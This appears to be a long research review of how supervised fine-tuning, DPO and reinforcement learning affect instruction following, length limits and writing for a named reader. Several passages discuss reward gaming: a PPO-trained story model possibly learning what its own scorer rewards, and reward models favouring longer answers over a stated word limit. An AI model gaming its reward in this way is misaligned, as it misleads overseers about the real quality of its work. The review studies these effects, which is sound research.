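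DPO's advantage disappears on IFEval, where supervised training lowered the score by 3.7 points and DPO lowered it by 4.5. This is the most direct evidence in these projects on whether training on comparisons reduces broken constraints when the preferred answers stay the same, and it doesn't favour comparisons.

The way the pairs were built offers a likely explanation. Qwen3 32B scored 87.4% on IFEval and Qwen3 0.6B scored 62.3%. Suppose the training requests were as hard as IFEval's and the two models' misses were independent. Then the preferred answer would comply and the rejected one would fail in

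0.874 × (1 − 0.623) ≈ 33%

of the pairs. In about 8%, the rejected answer would be the only one to comply. In the other 59%, the two answers would both comply or both fail, so the constraints would say nothing about which was better.

Only about 11% of the prompts in this dataset came from collections built around precise instructions. On these assumptions, compliance would explain the label in roughly 4% of all pairs, plus any such pairs among the ordinary prompts. From the other pairs, the model would mostly learn what distinguishes a large model's answers from a small one's. Pairs whose answers differ only on one qualifier could well work better, as Cheng and colleagues found with corrected answers.

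In the second experiment, reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score by about five points without any DPO beforehand, and adding DPO first made no clear difference, which suggests that the gain came from the reward. Ettinger and colleagues still recommend DPO before reinforcement learning because it gave the best average across the benchmarks. Each result comes from a single test run, so the half-point difference on IFEval means little.

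Reinforcement learning can also help without supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's RL-Zero training started directly from the base model, and one version was trained only on following precise instructions. Its reward rose during training, but the base model had already seen some instruction data, and a rising reward on training prompts is weaker evidence than a better score on new ones.

Another useful comparison would be with a model trained in the reverse order. *Represented but misread* lists checkpoints for *Apertus 1.5 8B*, which had reinforcement learning before DPO. Instruction-following scores for those checkpoints could show whether DPO still helps after reinforcement learning or undoes some of its gains.

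### How much is avoided damage?

Preference training may also look good because supervised training has done harm. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, a method that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. The researchers planted misleading patterns in the training data. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document contained a date even when the question didn't call for one. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem lay between 1 and 5.

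Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. Shuieh and colleagues used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on a wider range of examples. The table gives average accuracy across the three models. The maths row also averages over two patterns, and the document row over four.

| Task | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
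| Maths problems | 54.5 | 60.5 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Questions about a document | 44.2 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Instructions, excluded word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Instructions, maximum sentence length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

DPO and KTO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on maths but worse on documents. The instruction results are less helpful than they look, partly because nearly all models failed the two tests in the bottom rows, where correct training answers also ended each sentence with a particular word. DPO's 11.9% on the excluded word also comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0%, while the largest scored 0.3%.

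With a three-word vocabulary, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO performed about equally when the pattern affected 10% of the data. When it affected 90%, DPO scored four points higher than supervised fine-tuning, and KTO scored seven points higher. This is modest evidence that preference methods handle narrow data better, but it comes from only one kind of constraint.

All the models were Instruct versions with earlier post-training, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when preference training first follows supervised fine-tuning. The results may mostly reflect how much each method changed an already capable model. Lambert and colleagues measured 83.4% for the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, the source of the maths problems. In tests by Shuieh and colleagues, that model scored about 80% after DPO on data with 10% contamination, but only 51% to 53% after supervised fine-tuning.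 The two groups' test conditions differed, but supervised fine-tuning seems to have damaged an ability that DPO left mostly intact.

The results on document questions fit the same explanation. DPO's accuracy stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern, as it would if training had changed little. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning learned more from the data, including unwanted patterns. Their accuracy reached 46.5% in one dataset with 10% contamination, but fell to 10.8% when 90% of the correct training answers were "no answer".

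The training settings made this outcome more likely. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data three times, while DPO went through it once. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, almost seven times as high. The study therefore compares the methods as they are typically used and doesn't isolate the effect of learning from comparisons.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, look at damage more directly. Their models played a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the harder test. The change is a little like a qualifier, because the model has to do a familiar task under a condition it hasn't practised.

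Accuracy under the new rule rose early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept improving. PPO then restored much of the lost accuracy.

| Model | Best during SFT | After full SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

PPO restored about three quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost. Neither model did better than its own best supervised version. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities rather than creating them. When supervised training went on for too long, PPO could no longer recover the lost accuracy.

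Their analysis of the models' weights supports this account. A weight matrix breaks down into a set of directions, each with a strength. Training barely changed the strengths but rotated the directions. Restoring the original directions, either for the strongest fifth of them or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the accuracy under the new rule. The ability apparently remained in the model, and further training made it harder to use.

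If the same thing happens with qualifiers, the gain from a later stage will partly depend on when supervised training stopped, because training for too long leaves more to repair. But the evidence for that is thin, since it comes from two models with low scores on a card game. InstructGPT's supervised model is a partial counterexample. Contractors liked its answers better after many passes through the demonstrations, even though its loss on new examples had started to rise after the first pass. In one respect, reinforcement learning also did more than repair the Olmo 3 models, since it took them well above their best published supervised scores.

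### Better demonstrations

The strongest case against crediting preference training with most of the improvement comes from experiments that change only the demonstrations. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues first trained a model on 100,000 demonstrations, mostly of maths, science and code, and it scored 35.7 on IFEval. When they added up to 100,000 more demonstrations with precise instructions, the score rose to 70.4. That gain of almost 35 points is larger than any from DPO or reinforcement learning in the stage-by-stage results.

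The gain looks more impressive than it would with a complete dataset because the starting point was low. The Instruct models began with a broader mix, and adding demonstrations with precise instructions raised their IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1. This 12.4-point gain is still larger than the largest gain from DPO. Extra data alone doesn't explain it, because adding maths demonstrations lowered the score to 54.0 and adding ordinary conversations lowered it to 59.7.

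Supervised training on demonstrations that included reasoning also helped. An early version of the smaller Instruct model scored 84.7 when it learned from these demonstrations first, and 81.0 when it learned only from direct answers. DPO added 0.3 points to the finished model's score.

InstructGPT provides an older example, which measures overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to the supervised model trained on the contractors' 13,000 prompts in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 version in 26.8%. Choosing more suitable demonstrations therefore made about as much difference to the contractors as adding PPO did. LIMA's improvement on structured requests after six extra demonstrations also suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters.

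Better demonstrations could thus close much of the gap on hard constraints, particularly for a model whose first dataset contained few examples of such constraints, but they may not close all of it. The smaller Olmo Think model had about 359,000 demonstrations with precise instructions in its final dataset, and reinforcement learning still raised its IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2. Adding more demonstrations works only if the new answers are better than the old ones, as the failed attempt to copy Qwen3 32B shows.

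The two kinds of training are also hard to separate. QwQ-32B, which wrote the Olmo demonstrations for precise instructions, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues then used programs to check its answers and kept only those that met the constraints. So although the Olmo models learned from these answers by imitation, their training already reflected a judgement about which answers were good enough.

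## Do models suit their answers to the reader named in the request?

Models with preference training do change their answers for different readers, but often not enough. When GPT-4 wrote explanations for three levels of education, human raters matched only about half of them to the intended level. Newer models reliably write longer answers for more expert readers, but don't reliably use more technical words. IFEval's programs can't measure whether an answer suits its reader, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

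### Measuring how well a text suits its reader

Readability formulas are the oldest automatic measure. Flesch Reading Ease, which dates from 1948, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

Higher scores mean easier text. By the usual conversion, text scoring 90 to 100 suits an 11-year-old, text scoring 60 to 70 suits readers aged 13 to 15, and text scoring below 30 suits university graduates. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level weights the same counts differently to give a US school grade.

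Researchers dispute these formulas because they use only the lengths of words and sentences. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength" as an answer that might satisfy a physics graduate who asks why the sky is blue. That sentence scores 34, the same as "My grandmother eats bananas". "A quark has spin one half" scores 116, beyond the easy end of the scale, because every word has one syllable.

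Another approach is to count uncommon words. Joshi and colleagues measure the share of words outside a list of the 2,000 most common in English, and other researchers use a list of 3,000 familiar words. Such a count would include "quark", but it doesn't distinguish between rare words that the text explains and those it leaves unexplained.

Researchers can also build a program that scores difficulty by training it on texts that people have sorted by level. Many use the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a scale for language learners that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Its official descriptions are broad, so two experts may well put the same short text at different, neighbouring levels.

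Human judgement is the most direct measure of whether an answer suits its reader. Raters can guess who a text is for without being told, or the intended readers can report whether they understood it. Joshi and colleagues found that three automatic scores (Flesch Reading Ease, the share of uncommon words and estimated reading time) correlated with their raters' judgements. Such scores are therefore more useful for comparing large sets of answers than for judging a single one.

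### Two studies from 2023

Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, put 100 science questions to four models and varied the age, education or level of difficulty requested. ChatGPT's answers had an average Flesch score of 17.3 for an 11-year-old reader and 17.5 for a reader aged 22 or 23. Across all models and targets, only about 15% of answers fell in the recommended range.

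Averaged over the seven age groups, the four models scored between 12% and 15%, which is roughly what a model would score if it ignored the reader completely. The age groups have separate ranges that together cover the scale, so an answer usually falls in exactly one of them. A model that gave the same answer to every age would therefore be right for one group in seven, or 14% of the time. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 had been through preference training, while T0 and Flan-T5 had only learned from demonstrations of language tasks, but preference training made no visible difference on this measure.

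The formula may have missed real differences, though. Rooein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell answers for children from answers for adults, and report that it did so reliably, scoring about 0.95 out of 1 for each model. But it scored 0.954 on both Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, even though their answers averaged 12 and 103 words respectively, which makes the result less convincing. The data covered 21 kinds of prompt. If the classifier had to separate one kind from all the others, it could be right 20 times in 21, or 95.2% of the time, by always giving the more common label. The paper doesn't describe the test in enough detail to rule this out.

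Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2023), in *Flesch or Fumble?*, asked six models to continue stories for US second-graders. None reached that level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. ChatGPT came closer as the prompts became more detailed. Its stories scored at grade 8.8 when the prompt named no reader and at grade 4.6 when the prompt named the grade and described the scale. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi credit this improvement to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

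The ranking changed when the target was level A2, the second lowest on the CEFR scale, and a trained classifier checked the result. ChatGPT hit that level at most 13% of the time, usually because it wrote one level too high. Flan-T5 hit it 85% of the time even when the prompt named no level, so it was writing simply by default rather than following the request. Longform-T5, fine-tuned only on demonstrations, improved from 54% to 81% as the prompts became more detailed, so a model can evidently learn to respond to a named level without preference training.

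### GPT-4's explanations for three levels of education

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger test with human raters. They had GPT-4 produce about 30,000 questions beginning with "why", then removed duplicates and specialist questions, which left 13,392, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" For each question, they asked models to write explanations for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

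The human study used 400 of the questions, with three GPT-4 explanations for each. Raters acted as teachers, read each explanation without knowing its intended level, and chose the level it seemed to suit. Three people rated each explanation, and the majority's choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Raters thought most of the explanations were for high-school readers. Results were similar for science and non-science questions.

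For 40 of the questions, Joshi and colleagues also collected texts from the web, and these matched their intended level 79% of the time. They describe the texts as the work of lay people, but two of the paper's authors chose them. Those two looked for elementary explanations on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", high-school ones on blogs and general websites, and graduate ones in research papers. The comparison favours the web texts, because people picked them for their apparent level while GPT-4 had one attempt at each explanation. But it also suggests that raters can usually tell the three levels apart, so their confusion can't explain most of GPT-4's misses.

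The prompt may have made GPT-4's task harder. Joshi and colleagues wanted to test whether the content itself changed, so they instructed the model not to add greetings or "ornamental words", because it tended to add details such as "playing in the park" when writing for the elementary level. An ordinary user would not forbid such details, and these details might have helped raters recognise the intended reader.

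The researchers then used automatic measures on the full set of questions and on three more models. The table gives average Flesch scores.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

The averages for the first three models move in the right direction but start much too low. GPT-4's elementary explanations suit readers aged 15 to 18 by the usual conversion.

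The scores also overlap heavily. GPT-4's scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points at each level. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would be easier than a randomly chosen high-school one only about 66% of the time, and easier than a graduate one about 82% of the time. Some of this spread comes from the questions, since an explanation of photosynthesis needs longer words than one about flags. Two explanations of the same question, written for different levels, would probably differ more consistently.

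Unlike the other three models, DeepSeek's distilled model scores about the same whichever reader the request names. It's also the only one of the four trained on demonstrations alone, which were a larger model's answers. This suggests that preference training may help models suit their answers to a named reader. But the demonstrations were mostly reasoning problems, which seldom call for a particular audience, and that could explain the result equally well.

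Some mismatches went the other way, and raters judged explanations meant for high-school or graduate readers to be elementary. These explanations answered questions that resembled posts on "Explain Like I'm Five" more than other questions did. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gives simple answers to questions that usually appear with simple answers. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if a model had learned to predict an answer's style from its subject and paid too little attention to the named reader.

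In a second human study, people judged explanations for themselves. The participants were adults whose education had ended at elementary or high school, and graduates in physics or psychology. An explanation counted as informative if it told the participant something new that they could connect to what they already knew. Participants who learned nothing new moved to a harder explanation, and those who couldn't make the connection moved to an easier one.

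The web texts were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms. GPT-4 did worst with the physicists, who found an informative explanation at their level for only 19% of questions. This study used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had already matched to the intended level, so an explanation can look right to a teacher and still not help the reader. Neither study included children, and an explanation that suits an adult who left school early may not suit a six-year-old, who lacks the adult's decades of experience.

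### Five versions of the same answer

Joshi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Panigrahi and August (2026) tested newer models in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*. They gave each model 98 scientific queries with reports that experts had written in reply, and asked it to rewrite each report for five readers: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The model wrote all five versions of a report in response to one prompt.

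They measured jargon as the share of words outside the list of 3,000 familiar ones, and information as the number of separate facts GPT-4.1 found in the text. They also recorded length. All three were supposed to rise at each of the four steps between readers. In a second test, the readers were a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each measure rose at all four steps.

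| Model | Jargon, college student to senior researcher | Information, same readers | Length, same readers | Jargon, child to expert | Information, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 98.0 | 18.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 14.3 | 76.5 | 26.5 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7 | 42.9 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 45.9 | 32.7 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 40.8 |
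| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 99.0 | 46.9 | 36.7 |

Length rose far more reliably than jargon or information, but a longer answer isn't always harder. In one example, Claude's version for a more advanced reader was longer because it explained a term in plain words, and it had less jargon and less information.

Panigrahi and August call GPT-5.1's 51% for information "close to chance level". That would be true of a single step, where a random change goes up about half the time. The figure covers four steps, however, and four coin tosses all come up heads only

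0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

of the time. Even 6% is too high for a model that ignores the reader. Its five versions would have their values in random order, and only one of the 120 possible orders rises at every step, which gives a chance of 0.8%. GPT-5.1's success rates at the four separate steps were 82%, 93%, 79% and 86%, and multiplying them gives 51%. The model usually moved in the right direction, and the low total comes from requiring four successes in a row.

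GPT-5.1 was much worse at adjusting its jargon for the most expert readers. Its jargon rose for 95% of queries between the college student and the junior PhD student, but for only 28% between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher. For more than 70% of queries, it used less jargon for the senior researcher when it should have used more. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since a postdoctoral researcher may know as many technical terms as a senior colleague. The difference between the child and the teenager is much clearer, and there jargon rose for at least 98% of queries with every model.

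In the test, these models could distinguish broad groups of readers but didn't produce a steady scale of difficulty, which matters to someone who wants to adjust an answer. Panigrahi and August first tried the idea of adjustable answers with 16 people, who used a slider to choose among five versions from GPT-5 mini. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

The test only compares versions with each other, so it can't show whether the child's version is simple enough for a child. The second set of readers is also a poor match for the queries, since few children ask about "optomechanical cooling". Panigrahi and August collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. All the models in the table are finished products trained on more than demonstrations, so their later training didn't remove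 the failures that remain.

### Keeping to a level during a conversation

Tutoring is harder than writing one explanation, because the model has to keep suiting its answers to the same learner. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) told four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to teach Spanish at level A1, B1 or C1. They simulated 360 nine-turn conversations in which the same model played both tutor and student.

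The tutors began at different levels of difficulty, with the easiest Spanish for beginners. During the conversations, their messages became more difficult at every level and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift. Xu and colleagues found no comparable decline with hard constraints in conversations of up to ten turns, but in their test the model wrote only the final answer. A tutor's own earlier messages stay in the conversation, and one that is slightly too difficult makes the next more likely to be too difficult as well.

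The simulated student may have added to the drift. Its prompt said that it was learning Spanish but didn't specify a level, so a supposed beginner could have written fluently. A human tutor might also use harder language with such a student.

Real learners had similar trouble with prompted models. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025), six university students of Japanese, most of them beginners, talked to versions of Qwen 2.5 72B. With prompting alone, they could understand 39.4% of the model's replies. The researchers then added a separate classifier that predicted the difficulty of each unfinished reply and made tokens that led towards simple Japanese more likely. With the classifier, the students understood 83.3% of replies.

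The classifier left the model's parameters unchanged and could only choose among the 50 tokens that the model ranked highest. The model could therefore write replies that beginners understood, but prompts didn't get it to do so consistently. The difference is large, though the exact percentages are uncertain with six students and 36 replies per method.

### What supervised tuning and reinforcement learning add

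Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison by training stage in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*. They gave models a plot and asked for a short story at one of the six CEFR levels, numbered 1 to 6. A scoring program estimated each story's level, and the error was the square of the difference between that estimate and the requested level. For example, a story requested at level 2 that scores 4 has an error of 4.

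Suppose a model ignored the request and always wrote at 3.5, the middle of the scale. Its average error would be

(2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5²) / 6 ≈ 2.92.

Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already been through preference training, had an error of 2.76 when the prompt only named the level, hardly better than a model that ignored the level.

| Model | Prompt names the level | Best prompt | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO |
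|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.76 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.68 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested |

The best prompts described all six levels and included an example at the requested one. For supervised fine-tuning, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,000 demonstrations from 1,000 plots, with two randomly chosen levels for each plot. The training data therefore often included the same plot written for different readers, unlike most collections of demonstrations. This training reduced Llama's error to 0.81, from 1.53 with the best prompt.

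PPO then halved Llama's error to 0.39, the same as that of the GPT-4 prompt used to write the demonstrations. The resulting model was named CALM. PPO improved Mistral much less, and with only 50 test plots that improvement could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's error more than PPO did, even measured from the best prompt. Demonstrations built for the purpose can evidently teach a model to suit a reader quite well.

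In the PPO stage, Malik and colleagues used no preference pairs and rewarded the model with the same automatic score they used to measure the result, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what scores well. They took some precautions, such as leaving text length out of the scorer so that the model couldn't reach a level just by writing more or less. In a blind test, 13 volunteers could also tell which of two CALM stories was harder, more reliably as the gap between the scores grew. But they rated CALM's language slightly below GPT-4's, at 4.3 against 4.6 out of 5, and too much PPO training made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

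*LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google used human preferences for a related purpose, to train a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for tutoring. Each demonstration began with an instruction describing how the tutor behaved in that conversation. The team avoided vague instructions because a model "learns to ignore instructions that are not useful for predicting" the tutor's replies. Models can likewise learn to ignore any qualifier that doesn't help predict the reply.

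For preference training, raters judged the model's replies by how closely they followed the instruction, so the labels directly reflected the qualifier. The team reports that supervised fine-tuning helped "somewhat" and that reinforcement learning was "significantly more effective". It says this is because preference judgements often capture subtle differences in how a tutor interprets an instruction over a long conversation. That is plausible for a request such as "use language that is easier to understand for a non-native speaker", which many answers would only partly satisfy. But the team gives no scores for each stage. Experts preferred the finished model to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that result combines the effects of the new demonstrations and the new preference data.

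Later work applies the same approach to a reader's tastes rather than their level. In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite stories for people with different preferences. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the task, then reinforcement learning with a reward model. The reward model takes the reader's profile and the story as input, and was trained on rankings of several rewrites for the same profile. In a pilot study with ten readers, changing only a story's style raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51. Changing the style and adding details that fitted the plot raised it to 4.27. A readability formula or a count of uncommon words would not measure most of that improvement.

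## Which failures survive preference training, and which does it cause?

After preference training, models still exceed length limits, copy their own earlier mistakes and sometimes change what a user asked for without saying so. Preference training can also make a model worse at respecting a qualifier if the judges tend to like answers that break it. But it also brings some improvements that don't show up in IFEval scores. With supervised fine-tuning alone, one open model had a 30% chance of returning to its instruction after a single reply that ignored it. DPO raised that chance to 94%.

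### Judges that choose the wrong answer

A judge may notice how well an answer reads but overlook whether it follows the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) tested this with LLMBar, a set of paired answers, only one of which follows the instruction. In the adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction looks better.

In many of these pairs, the wrong answer is a response to a second instruction that resembles the first but asks for something different. For one group of pairs, weaker models wrote the right answers and stronger models wrote the wrong ones, which made the wrong ones more appealing on the surface. For example, if the first instruction were to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the second might ask for a summary of the Apollo 11 mission. The judge would have to choose between a plain explanation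 for a child and a polished article for adults.

Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right half the time, so something about the wrong answers must have led these judges to choose them. GPT-4 was the best judge but fell well short of human experts. The study's best new prompting strategy improved GPT-4's result by 10%.

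These LLMBar pairs were chosen to mislead judges, so the results don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. But even a mild version of the same bias would do harm in training. If judges chose the child's version only 40% of the time, the formula predicts that training under a KL penalty of 0.5 would cut the share of suitable answers from 30% to 16%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on new prompts written by people, to avoid reusing questions from other benchmarks. The models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six groups, one of which tests precise instruction following. In five of the groups, each case has one good answer and three bad ones.

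The 20-point drop doesn't mean that reward models had become worse or that the new prompts were that much harder. The first RewardBench compared two answers at a time, so a model could score 50% by guessing, while picking one answer out of four by guessing gives 25%. Suppose a reward model prefers the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would prefer the good answer to all three bad ones in

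0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of cases. The change of format could therefore explain most of the drop, though less of it if the errors cluster in the same cases. An average over six groups also says little about qualifiers, because a reward model could be good at recognising unsafe answers and poor at checking a length.

The test by Peng and colleagues, in which QwQ-32B failed on most pairs, is more direct evidence about constraints.

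Judges also need to handle instructions that apply to a whole conversation. *IF-RewardBench* draws 393 of its 842 instructions from single requests, 202 from longer conversations and 247 from system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes before a conversation begins. In the last two groups, the qualifier may be far from the answer, which is another reason a judge might overlook it.

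One way to address these problems is to tell the judge what to look for. An ordinary reward model, r(x, y), receives only the request and the answer, so it must infer which parts of the request matter. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes reward models that compute S(P, x, y), where P is a principle written in ordinary language, such as "prefer the answer a six-year-old would understand". A different principle could reverse the ranking of the same two answers. *Beyond Rubrics* gives judges written guidance, which it calls a skill, and sets aside 500 RewardBench 2 cases for developing it.

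Both methods point the judge to the qualifier, but the judge still has to assess it correctly. For example, a principle about word counts won't help a judge that can't count words. Training with a better judge also doesn't guarantee a better model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that progress in evaluating reward models hasn't brought matching progress in the language models trained with them. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo's IFEval score fell when they replaced the judge with a stronger one.

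### A preference for longer answers

The best-known bias in preference data is towards longer answers, a tendency that *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) treats as well established. Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the subject. The bias becomes harmful when a reward model learns to score answers higher just for being longer, or when the user wants a short answer.

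The evidence on confident tone is less direct. Crowd workers gave high ratings to the imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues, whose answers had ChatGPT's tone but not its knowledge. The workers may have liked the confident tone, or they may not have checked the facts.

The evidence that preference training makes models depend on lists and other formatting is even weaker. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that tuned models write much less when their usual punctuation and layout are banned. That dependence could have come from judges who reward lists and headings during preference training, or from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations full of them.

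Most preference pairs do little to teach a model to match its response length to the request. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, publicly released post-training data contain few instructions about length. A typical pair has a prompt with no length limit, and the label implies that one response's length suits the prompt better than the other's.

A learned bias towards longer answers can outweigh a stated word limit. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's reward for every word and 0.3 if the answer meets the user's limit. The user asks for at most 100 words. A 90-word answer gets 0.9 for its length and 0.3 for complying, a total of 1.2. A 150-word answer gets 1.5 for its length alone. Training will therefore push the language model towards the longer answer, even though the reward model gives credit for meeting the limit.

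This is probably one reason, along with poor counting, why length was the condition that chat models met least often on ComplexBench.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested models on prompts that set a maximum number of words and found that leading models of the time, which had been through preference training, often exceeded it. To fix this, the paper adds length limits to the prompts in the preference data. For example, if judges preferred a 150-word answer to a 90-word one, adding a 100-word limit makes the 90-word answer the preferred one, while adding a 200-word limit leaves the original label unchanged.

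When the data includes both versions, the model has to use the limit, much as Zhang and colleagues' paired requests made a model use other qualifiers. Models trained on such pairs kept to limits better, which suggests that the choice of pairs in preference training had caused part of the problem and that a different choice could correct it.

Park and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, instead changed the training objective by adding a length penalty to DPO, so that a model can't gain reward just by writing more. This helps when answers are generally too long. But the penalty is the same regardless of the request, so it can't teach a model to write 50 words for one user and 500 for another. Ettinger and colleagues' push for concise answers in Olmo's preference data has the same limitation.

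Violations may also fall because answers contain too little, since a very short answer meets almost any maximum. *LARFT* (2026) trains models to follow length instructions in general, using English and Chinese material from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its tests measure how far an answer's length differs from the length requested, and some also measure text quality. It also uses general tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following to check that training on length doesn't damage other abilities.

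### Reminding a model of its first instruction

A user may also set a condition at the start of a conversation and expect it to apply to every later reply. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported that early versions of their chat model, which had already been through preference training, tended to forget such instructions after a few turns. They treated the problem with a method called Ghost Attention, which works as follows:

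1. Take a conversation and attach an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every user message.
2. Let the latest preference-trained model write the replies. With the reminder in every message, it stays in character.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, leaving earlier turns out of the loss.

Ghost Attention trains the model to reply as it would with constant reminders of an instruction, though it sees the instruction only once. The instructions in the training data concerned hobbies, languages and public figures, and the trained model kept to such instructions for at least 20 turns.

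Supervised fine-tuning on specially built demonstrations fixed the forgetting in a model that had already had preference training. So supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to keep following an instruction, and the model probably forgot because its earlier data contained too few long conversations in which one instruction mattered throughout. It already had the ability to stay in character, since it did so when reminded.

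But the preference-trained model wrote the replies that it then learned to imitate. Preference training had helped to produce a model that could follow the instruction with reminders, and supervised fine-tuning taught it to follow the instruction without them. Neither method alone would have been enough with the data Meta started with.

Instructions still fade in newer models in some tests but not in others. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models followed instructions less well as the text they had to handle grew longer. Xu and colleagues found no decline over ten turns, but their models, unlike the Spanish tutors, had no earlier replies of their own that could mislead them.

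### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how strongly a model's apparent past behaviour can override an explicit instruction. Each conversation begins with an instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then insert 1 to 50 exchanges in which they have written the assistant's replies, all in French. Finally, the user asks another question and the model responds.

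The main experiment had 13 kinds of conflict between the instruction and the earlier replies. In five, each side used a different fixed phrase, such as "USA" and "EU". The other eight called for a full reply, and the conflicts were between one language and another, JavaScript and Python, a casual style and a formal one, and liking helpfulness and disliking it. The conflict between casual and formal styles is the closest to writing for a child, because the model has to keep the content and change the style.

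The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over the kinds of conflict and over twelve conversation lengths. Half of those lengths have eight or fewer contrary replies, so a model that always obeyed through eight contrary replies and never after that would score 50%.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full replies | Contrary replies at which following falls to half or less, full replies |
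|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| Hermes 4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% | 1 |

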